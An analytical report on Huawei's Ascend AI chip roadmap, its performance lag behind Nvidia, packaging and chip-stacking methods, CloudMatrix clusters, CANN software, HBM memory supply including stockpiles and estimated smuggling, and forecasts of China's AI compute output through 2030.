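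### Whether the new schedule shortens the lag

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch dates of its 960 chips. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. A year earlier Huawei had announced the whole 960 family for the fourth quarter of 2027. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is also twice what Huawei had led people to expect.

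Epoch AI estimated before this change that Huawei's chips would trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. One of its reference points was the Ascend 970 of late 2028, the first Ascend it expected to come close to the B200 of late 2024. With the new figures, the lag depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Ascend chip | Nvidia chip of similar speed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 960DT, early 2027 | H100, 2022 | more than 4 years |
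| 4-bit arithmetic | 970, 2028 | B300, 2025 | about 3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 960DT, early 2027 | B200, late 2024 | just over 2 years |

For 4-bit arithmetic, the lag has fallen from about four years to about three, but mostly because Huawei changed the chip's design. The old roadmap had the 970 running four times as fast as the 950, which would have meant 4 PFLOP/s at 8 bits and 8 PFLOP/s at 4 bits. The new figures are 3.6 and 14 PFLOP/s, so Huawei has given more of the chip to 4-bit work without making it faster at 8 bits. This helps more with running models that work at such low precision than with training, for which DeepSeek, for example, uses 8-bit numbers.

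The earlier date also halves the gap that Epoch AI expected in 2027. Rubin will be about nine times as fast as the 960DT at 4 bits, rather than 17.5 times as fast as a 950. That is still wider than the nearly sevenfold gap between the B300 and the 950.

Such an early launch is plausible because the 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950, so Huawei doesn't have to wait for a new one. But an early launch doesn't guarantee that Huawei can make the chip in volume. According to WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026), the 950DT was expected on Huawei's cloud only in August 2026, so the 960DT would replace it within about half a year. The 960DT also needs twice as much fast memory per chip, and fast memory is already scarce in China. Even in the state-run Global Times, the economist Liu Gang warned that an innovative architecture is not enough "if manufacturing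 capacity cannot keep up" (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). The estimate of three to four years therefore still holds for arithmetic, but if Huawei can obtain the memory, it is now too long for memory bandwidth.

### Larger packages

SMIC's next process would contribute little to these gains. Even if the 970 uses N+4, which is about 21% denser, going from 1 to 3.6 PFLOP/s would take about three times as much logic silicon (3.6 / 1.21), unless Huawei raises the clock speed or improves the circuits. The 950 has two logic dies, so the 970 might need the equivalent of six.

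The manufacturer can test dies before packaging and throw away the bad ones, so adding dies to a package doesn't compound the logic yield loss. The packaging loss grows, however, because the packaging firm can damage or misplace each added die or memory stack. The 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If 80 percent of its packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, and failures are independent, each of the ten parts is packaged successfully with probability 0.80^(1/10), or about 97.8 percent. At that rate, a package with 20 parts works 64 percent of the time, and one with 30 parts works 51 percent of the time.

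Suppose a factory has 100 good logic dies and enough memory. It can build 50 two-die packages, of which 40 work. With four dies in each package, it can build 25, of which 16 work, and these have the computing power of 32 two-die chips. With six dies in each, the working packages have the computing power of about 26 two-die chips. Larger packages make each chip faster but can reduce the total computing power Huawei gets from its wafers. Every failed package wastes its good dies and memory. Practice should improve the yield, and taller memory stacks would reduce the number of parts.

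Chinese packaging firms such as JCET have decades of experience, so Huawei depends less on weak suppliers for packaging than for lithography. But TSMC is also enlarging its packages, and plans to go from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

### LogicFolding

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting a circuit between two or more logic dies and stacking them. HBM also stacks dies, but it connects them with balls of solder that are too large and too far apart for logic. LogicFolding instead uses hybrid bonding, in which the manufacturer polishes two dies until they are extremely flat and joins their copper pads directly. This allows far more connections in the same area.

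The main benefit is shorter wires. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path, and a signal takes longer to cross a wide die than to go straight up to the next layer. Long wires also need buffers, small circuits that restore the signal along the way. Shorter wires need fewer buffers, which saves space and power.

Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, the 2026 Kirin, has 54 percent more transistors per unit of footprint, uses 41 percent less power and reaches a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. Two fully used layers of equal density would have doubled the transistor count, so the second layer adds only about half as much as the first. Bùi's headline for the teardown compares the design to AMD's 3D V-Cache, which stacks extra cache memory on a processor. If the Kirin's second die is also mostly cache, Huawei has not yet shown that it can split the most time-critical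 logic between layers.

Heat will be a much bigger problem in an AI chip than in a phone chip. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, or about 0.07 W per mm² for a 137 mm² die. The 910C is rated at 700 W, or about 0.5 W per mm² across its two 665 mm² dies, although the memory draws part of that power. Folding the same circuit into half the footprint would double the power per mm², and the heat from one layer would have to escape through the other. If folding saved as much power as Huawei reports for the Kirin, the saving would cancel most of the increase, but nobody has shown this for a large chip.

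Stacking also compounds yield losses. Epoch AI calculates that at a 70 percent yield for phone dies, about half of two-die stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7), but at the 12 percent yield of an 800 mm² die, only 1 to 2 percent would. This calculation applies if Huawei bonds whole wafers together, because good dies can then be bonded to defective ones. Some machines instead bond dies one at a time, using only those that have passed a test, which avoids most of the compounding.

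Yield also depends on how much silicon Huawei adds. If it splits an 800 mm² circuit into two layers of 400 mm², about 35 percent of each layer's dies work, so both layers work in about 12 percent of stacks, the same yield as for a single 800 mm² die. The losses become extreme only when Huawei stacks two dies that are already as large as possible. Either way, stacking doesn't fit more transistors on a wafer, because a folded chip takes up less space but uses as much silicon as the same circuit laid flat. LogicFolding therefore does little for a company that is short of wafers.

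In the longer term, Huawei wants to stack memory on logic. Today, data enters a logic die through its edges. Doubling the die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so its capacity for arithmetic grows faster than the connections that supply it with data. Memory bonded to the face of the die could connect across its whole area.

Huawei can buy most of the bonding machines because export controls largely don't cover them, but the controls do cover some of the tools for making the vertical connections. Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonders, earned 45 percent of its revenue in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 27 percent in the first half of the year. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, but its memory chips run cooler than logic chips and tolerate defects better.

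Huawei plans to use the technique only in phone chips until 2030, when the Ascend 990 will be the first folded AI chip. It aims for phone chips with 292 million transistors per mm² of footprint by 2030 and 400 million in 2031, and it equates the 2031 figure with a 1.4 nm process. Even if Huawei met that target, its transistors would still be 5 nm-class, so Epoch AI expects the chip to be less power-efficient and more expensive than a true 1.4 nm chip.

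### CloudMatrix and the SuperPoDs

A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by a company's fastest network. Its chips can share the work on one model almost as if they were a single machine, while slower links connect one domain to the next. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a domain of 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, compared with 72 chips in one rack for Nvidia's current domain, the NVL72.

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip (TB/s) | Date |
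|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | in use |
| Atlas 950 | up to 8,192 | 1.0 | late 2026 |
| Ascend 960 supernode | 4,096 | 1.1 | second half of 2027 |
| NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | in use |
| NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | late 2026 |
| NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

The CloudMatrix beats Nvidia's rack in total arithmetic. At 16 bits, its 384 chips reach about 289 PFLOP/s, against 180 for 72 B300s. Both networks are non-blocking, meaning that all the chips in a domain can send data to any others at full speed at the same time. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of these systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

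Each of the Atlas 950's 8,192 chips can send data into the network at 1 TB/s, but that rate may not hold across the whole system. Epoch AI describes the network as a hierarchy in which 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips and eight pods form the system. Neighbouring chips may exchange data at the full rate, but messages to a distant pod pass through several shared links. If those links could carry only a quarter of what the chips send, and every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would get 0.25 TB/s. Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between two halves of the system, which would show how much the rate drops.

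A fair comparison would use Huawei and Nvidia systems of equal computing power. About 1,640 B300s match the 8-bit speed of 8,192 Ascend 950s, and they fill 23 Nvidia racks. The bandwidth of each Nvidia chip drops from 0.9 TB/s within a rack to 0.1 TB/s outside it. Huawei's network could therefore be better for traffic between racks, though Nvidia's system needs to send less of it.

Large domains suit mixture-of-experts models, which have many sub-networks ("experts") but use only a few for each piece of text. A developer can spread the experts over many weak chips, and the messages between them are small. Google also links up to 9,216 of its own AI chips in one system, although with a different network layout. Huawei's general approach is therefore sound, but its performance depends on whether the software can keep heavy traffic local.

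Huawei has also scaled back its clusters, at least for now. *华为全联接大会* (董静, 2026) notes that the Atlas 950 shown in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. The Ascend 960 supernode announced in September has 4,096, down from the 15,488 planned for the Atlas 960. A 1,024-chip machine is one pod of the full design, so it doesn't test the links between pods.

Large systems of weak chips use more power for the same amount of arithmetic. By the manufacturers' ratings, the chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix draw 269 kW and those in a B300 rack draw 86 kW, so the CloudMatrix chips use 3.1 times as much power to do 1.6 times as much arithmetic. Networking, cooling and other equipment add a good deal more. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems use about 23 MW. This is nearly 550 kW per system, or about 1.4 kW per chip, which is twice the chip's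 rating.

Huawei's 960 supernode cuts part of this overhead by converting electrical signals to light right next to the chips, which replaces tens of thousands of separate optical modules. Huawei puts the saving at more than 550 kW per system, or about 134 W per chip.

### CANN against CUDA

Software determines how much of a chip's peak speed a developer can use. In a test that Epoch AI cites, one popular program for serving models produced nearly five times as much text per chip as another on the same Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, has been in use since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and developers complain of its bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to move their training code to CANN.

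A good result on one task is still possible. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman interpret this as 60 percent of the H100's theoretical speed, which would mean the 910C reached about 80 percent of its own peak. But if DeepSeek compared it with the 700 to 750 trillion operations per second that an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C reached less than 60 percent of its peak.

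Huawei has tried to make switching from CUDA easier. Unlike earlier Ascends, the 950 supports the programming model on which CUDA is built, and Huawei gave up some die area to support it. In 2025 Huawei also promised to open-source CANN and to give outside developers 30,000 development boards and 1,500 PFLOP/s of computing power a year. If the computing figure refers to 16-bit speed, it equals about 2,000 Ascend 910Cs, enough to port and test software but not to train a large model.

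CANN could improve quickly if Chinese AI companies used it for their hardest work, because they would find its faults and report them to Huawei. Nvidia has benefited from this kind of feedback for years. Export controls push Chinese companies towards CANN, but many still prefer Nvidia chips for training when they can get them.

### Models trained on Ascend and other Chinese chips

Until recently there was little evidence of large training runs on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had used Western hardware for over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

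DeepSeek V4, released as a preview in April 2026, is a less clear case. DeepSeek optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that the chips had done some of the training. Pre-training, the stage in which the model learns from trillions of words, is the most demanding because the whole cluster has to exchange updates constantly. In much of the later training, the model generates answers that are then scored, and groups of chips can do this independently. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training, but finds no proof that they did the pre-training.

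Meituan, a Chinese local-commerce company, has made the stronger claim. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (adjustable values), on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters at a time, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A standard approximation puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

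6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan didn't name the chip, but it said each one had less than 80 gigabytes of memory. This rules out the 910C and points to something like the older Ascend 910B. Cunningham assumes that the chips did useful arithmetic at 30 percent of their peak speed, as in a Huawei training run on about 6,000 Ascends, and allows for failures and restarts. On these assumptions, Meituan's run would have taken about 33 days.

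The claim is therefore plausible. If true, it shows that Chinese developers can keep a very large cluster of domestic chips working on one model, and DeepSeek's failure with R2 looks more like a problem of software and operations than a limit of the chips. But Meituan did not publish the length of the run or the failure rate, so the efficiency is unknown. LongCat also scores well below the best models in third-party tests.

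Liang told investors that four Huawei chips were worth one of Nvidia's. Cunningham checked this by comparing the Ascend 950DT with the GB300, the rack version of the B300:

| Measure | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Generating answers | about 3 |
| Arithmetic in the same number format | about 5 |
| Training large models | 8 to 10 |

The values for generating answers and for training come from a model of the hardware, not measurements. In the same model, the 950DT uses about as much energy per word of output as the GB300, and the 910C uses about three times as much. If tests confirm this, extra power use will matter much less for running AI models than it would based on the CloudMatrix. The training ratio is the least favourable because it reflects both weaker arithmetic and more time lost to communication and failures.

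DeepSeek may soon test this approach at a much larger scale. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of these chips. At the CloudMatrix's 1.4 kW per chip, a gigawatt would power about 700,000 of them, more than twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### What Nvidia can do with the same methods

| Method | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
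| Larger packages | Ascend 960 and 970, 2027–28 | Two of the largest possible dies since Blackwell, bigger packages each year |
| Stacked logic | Ascend 990, 2030 | Feynman, reportedly 2028 |
| Larger domains | 4,096 to 8,192 chips | 576 chips in 2028, perhaps 1,152 with Feynman |
| Better memory | Its own designs, with memory from Chinese suppliers | Custom designs with the leading HBM makers |
| Software | CANN, still maturing | CUDA, with frontier developers as users |

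Nvidia could also build a hierarchical network of thousands of chips, but it has less reason to. Its chips are powerful enough to keep most of the heavy traffic within a rack, and a larger network would bring more optical parts, more failures and slower links between distant chips. Huawei accepts those drawbacks because it has no faster chip to offer. It can gain most on Nvidia by building these large networks, especially for running mixture-of-experts models.

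Nvidia can gain more transistors from packaging and stacking because its process is denser. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman to use TSMC's A16 process, which has roughly twice the density of the unfolded Ascend 970 from the same year. With a second layer, Feynman could have nearly four times as many transistors per unit of footprint as that Ascend chip. This would be more than 500 million per mm², above the 400 million that Huawei is aiming for in 2031.

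## Memory supply and forecasts of AI chip output

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Only about a sixth of those chips would use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The others would depend on a dwindling stock of foreign memory or on slower memory that suits fewer tasks. Chinese HBM production should grow quickly from 2027, but by then Nvidia will be getting far more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory.

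### Why memory can cap chip output

An Ascend 950DT needs two logic dies and four stacks of HBM, so Huawei can assemble chips only until it runs out of one or the other. With 10,000 wafers a month and a 35 percent yield, SMIC makes enough logic dies for 3.0 million chips a year. If Huawei has only 1.2 million HBM stacks, it can assemble 300,000 chips, and nine tenths of the dies go into storage. A higher yield at SMIC would then add to the stored dies without increasing the number of finished chips.

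Huawei can partly avoid this limit by using slower memory. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory found in phones and laptops. If a model takes up 80 gigabytes, the 950PR can read it from memory 20 times a second while generating an answer, and the 950DT can read it 50 times. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each read for many answers, but the 950DT is still faster as long as memory speed limits output.

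In 2025 Patel and colleagues dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Huawei nevertheless plans to use it in half of the AI chips it makes in 2026, which are meant for processing prompts.

### Making HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) describes three ingredients: the DRAM dies, a base die underneath that routes signals in and out, and the bonding that holds the stack together. The manufacturer etches holes 3 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre wide through each DRAM die and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias connect the dies vertically. The manufacturer must then grind the dies very thin before stacking 8, 12 or 16 of them on the base die.

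Bonding can fail at any layer. If each layer bonds correctly 95.6 percent of the time and failures are independent, 70 percent of eight-die stacks work (0.956⁸), as do 58 percent of twelve-die stacks and 49 percent of sixteen-die stacks. Each failed stack also wastes the good DRAM dies in it.

SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, heats the whole stack of dies at once and fills the gaps with a resin that carries heat away. Samsung and Micron press the dies together one at a time with a film between them. Zakaria reports that CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is adopting SK Hynix's method, which is faster and cools better but handles warped dies less well. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) treats CXMT's choice of method as still uncertain.

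The generations of HBM, from slowest to fastest, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E. Zakaria expects China to reach a weaker form of HBM4 and then struggle to advance further. Micron made two more generations of DRAM without EUV lithography after the one CXMT was producing in 2025, then began to use EUV. CXMT has since put the first of those two generations into mass production. The best HBM4 base dies also need an advanced logic process. Making the base die on a memory process would reduce bandwidth by about 10 percent, and a 12 nm logic die is another option. HBM4E would require both better DRAM and a better base die.

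### The foreign stockpile

The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million in total. Stacks from other suppliers brought the stockpile to about 13 million. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips if every package worked.

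Epoch AI estimates how much of it Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it finished 300,000 of the older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. Only 80 percent of packages worked, so Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 work.

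This remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, it had 1.5 million stacks left, enough for only 150,000 working chips.

Smuggling has added to the stockpile. Wang and colleagues believe that foreign HBM still reaches Chinese companies through third countries. Epoch AI infers the amount smuggled from unusually high revenue at two distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result speculative. It estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, and that memory smuggled in 2026 would be enough for 80,000 950DTs.

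The price may be too low. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory.

### CXMT and XMC

CXMT is already a large memory company. It had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier. HBM is a small part of its business, as the estimates by Wang and colleagues show:

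| End of year | CXMT's DRAM wafers per month | Wafers for HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The total for 2026 matches a separate model by Citrini Research. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* puts that total just 25,000 wafers a month below Micron's capacity. CXMT therefore has plenty of DRAM wafers, but it has had little commercial reason to turn them into HBM, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits and currently earns a much higher margin. Its operating margin was about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, and its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push CXMT to make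 more HBM, so their figure of 100,000 wafers in 2028 is partly a forecast of government policy.

CXMT also gets less HBM out of each wafer than its rivals. Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of the DRAM dies for its eight-die HBM3 stacks work and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, so about 25 percent of the potential output is usable. In October 2026, Reuters reported a similar yield of 20 to 30 percent for CXMT's newer HBM3E, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. CXMT has sent customers a second version meant to raise the yield.

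Reports disagree on when CXMT started producing HBM. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reported that CXMT had delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. According to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, whereas Reuters' sources said it had sent out samples and would start limited production by the end of December. The Information and Reuters may differ only in whether they count samples as production. Neither described large volumes, and Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

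XMC, a subsidiary of the flash-memory maker YMTC, is the second domestic source of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. The Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two other companies, JHICC and SwaySure, so XMC's output could grow faster than CXMT's. YMTC also plans to assemble HBM stacks with local partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*.

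Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that assembly could become a separate bottleneck. Wang and colleagues worry more about the DRAM dies and stacking them. They expect packaging to be easier because export controls restrict it less.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI matches each type of Ascend chip to the memory it can use. The stockpiled stacks are mostly an older type that fits the 910C but not the 950DT, and the 950PR needs no HBM. In the table, the last column multiplies the number of chips by about 0.5 H100-equivalents (H100e) for a 950 and 0.77 for a 910C:

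| Chip | Memory source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, and the difference comes from rounding. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100e, 26 times that total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated on 24 September 2026, gives the same result, under 4 percent. It says Huawei's share could be around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory.

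The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends on how quickly CXMT's production grows. Epoch AI makes two adjustments that together cut the estimate by three quarters. It treats 30,000 HBM wafers a month as CXMT's rate at the end of 2026, so the average for the year is much lower. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, so wafers started after July count towards 2027.

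Later reports suggest that even this is too high. If CXMT only began making HBM3 in the second half of 2026, the five-month lag between making memory and finishing chips leaves almost no time for finished chips that year. The HBM3E it planned to start producing in November or December can't be in finished chips before the spring of 2027. Yet Huawei is shipping HBM under its own brand, and Downing notes that Huawei has not named the manufacturer. The memory could be from earlier CXMT or XMC production, or foreign. If none of it were Chinese and Huawei found no replacement, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

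Prices support the view that memory is scarce. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, though a shortage of wafers from SMIC could also explain the weak sales.

### The gap on domestic memory alone

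The stockpile will not last beyond 2026, so Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 this is the 240,000 950DTs, worth about 120,000 H100e, or half a percent of Nvidia's output. The gap is the product of two factors:

gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
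| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Gap in compute | about 200 | about 100 |
| Nvidia's advantage in bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Gap in memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks in these forecasts because CXMT is growing from a very small base. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 65 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2028, down from 75 percent in 2026, because other Chinese designers will want more. With XMC's output added, Huawei would have about 9 percent of the world's HBM wafers. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share at 44 percent, roughly five times as much. Most of the difference between this ratio and the ratio of eleven would then come from CXMT's lower yields and the lag between wafers and finished chips.

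The second factor moves the other way because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to reach 38 PFLOP/s at 4 bits with 256 gigabytes of memory, or 0.148 PFLOP/s per gigabyte. Huawei's Ascend 960DT is due to reach 4 PFLOP/s with 288 gigabytes, or 0.014 PFLOP/s per gigabyte. Nvidia's figure is almost 11 times Huawei's, somewhat above the ratio of 9 that Epoch AI calculates for everything the companies will sell that year.

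By 2028, an extra gigabyte of HBM will be much less useful to Huawei than to Nvidia. Doubling China's HBM supply would halve the gap to a factor of about 50, but even matching Nvidia's supply would leave a gap of a factor of 9.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. The 950DT has slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's 2026 chips, which is why that ratio is 0.96. Using only domestic HBM, Huawei would ship 1.4 percent of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. Bandwidth is the better measure for generating answers, while arithmetic speed is better for training. Arithmetic speed has historically improved faster than bandwidth, so a lag of three or four years leaves Huawei less far behind in bandwidth.

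### More smuggling, or a much larger memory industry

Epoch AI tests its conclusion by supposing that Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply. Huawei's output would then rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

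There might not be enough logic dies either. The 960 is about as powerful as one H100, so 11 million H100e means about 11 million chips. Each has twice the arithmetic speed of a 950 on the same SMIC process, so it probably needs about twice the silicon. If 35 percent of 400 mm² dies and 80 percent of finished packages work, making these chips would take about 90,000 wafers a month, more than the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for all of SMIC's 7 nm-class production in 2027. Epoch AI assumes in its model that memory remains the limit through 2028, and says its figures are upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

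The 2030 scenario relies on legal growth instead. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by then, and some forecast 1.4 million wafers a month for China as a whole. Epoch AI assumes a more optimistic 2 million, with 30 percent going to HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the roughly 33,000 that CXMT and XMC would have at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

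Huawei's forecast output for 2030 is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. If Nvidia's output grew by 50 percent a year after 2028, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 5 to 8 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI calls this calculation much rougher than its other estimates. Huawei had not yet published specifications for the Ascend 980, so Epoch AI assumed 16 PFLOP/s at 4 bits and 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei has since announced 28 PFLOP/s at 4 bits but only 7.2 PFLOP/s at 8 bits. If the assumed memory per chip is right, the new speeds raise the estimate by three quarters for 4-bit work but lower it by about a tenth in H100e, which are based on 8-bit speed.

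### Other forecasts

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches similar shares without modelling memory. McGuire multiplies an assumed number of Huawei chips for each year by their speed. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and the high case doubles each number. Nvidia's production starts at 4.5 million in 2025 and grows by 50% each year.

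| Forecast | Year | Huawei's chips | Huawei's H100e | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 2026 | 1 million | 0.6 million | under 3% |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 2026 | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | under 4% |
| McGuire, high | 2026 | 2 million | 1.3 million | 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, CXMT's HBM only | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 0.2 million | no figure |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 | 0.12 million | 0.5% |
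| McGuire, median | 2027 | 2 million | 1 million | 1% |
| McGuire, high | 2027 | 4 million | 2 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | no figure | just under 1 million | 1% |

The H100e values for McGuire and for Patel and colleagues come from their chip counts, converted as before. McGuire's high case falls from 5 percent in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027 even though Huawei's chip output grows fivefold, because Nvidia also makes more chips and each one becomes much faster.

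In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Their estimate of what Huawei could build with CXMT's stacks is close to Epoch AI's, although they assumed the 910C and Epoch AI assumes the 950DT. Epoch AI's total for 2026 is five or six times as high because it also includes the 950PR and chips made with foreign memory. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more of it. That prediction now looks too low, mainly because of the 950PR.

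Press reports about Huawei's own plans also vary. In 2025, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, but a company's own target is weak confirmation because it may depend on memory that the company can't get.

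In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum is more optimistic and expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for HBM4-class memory in 2028. The date is conceivable, since Huawei's roadmap calls for memory between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of that year. But CXMT's HBM3E yields suggest that making enough HBM4 will take longer than learning to make it.

### Half the home market and a few percent of Nvidia's compute

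Futurum also estimates that Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, an almost 14-fold increase in nine quarters. This is compatible with Huawei's small share of compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips in 2025 is an average of 200,000 a quarter. At that rate, $4.73 billion is about $24,000 per chip, close to the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT.

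Huawei looks larger relative to Nvidia when measured by revenue than by computing power. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Huawei's 950DT costs about $40,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power, and Nvidia's B300 costs about $16,000. A dollar of 950DT sales therefore represents about two fifths as much computing power as a dollar of B300 sales.

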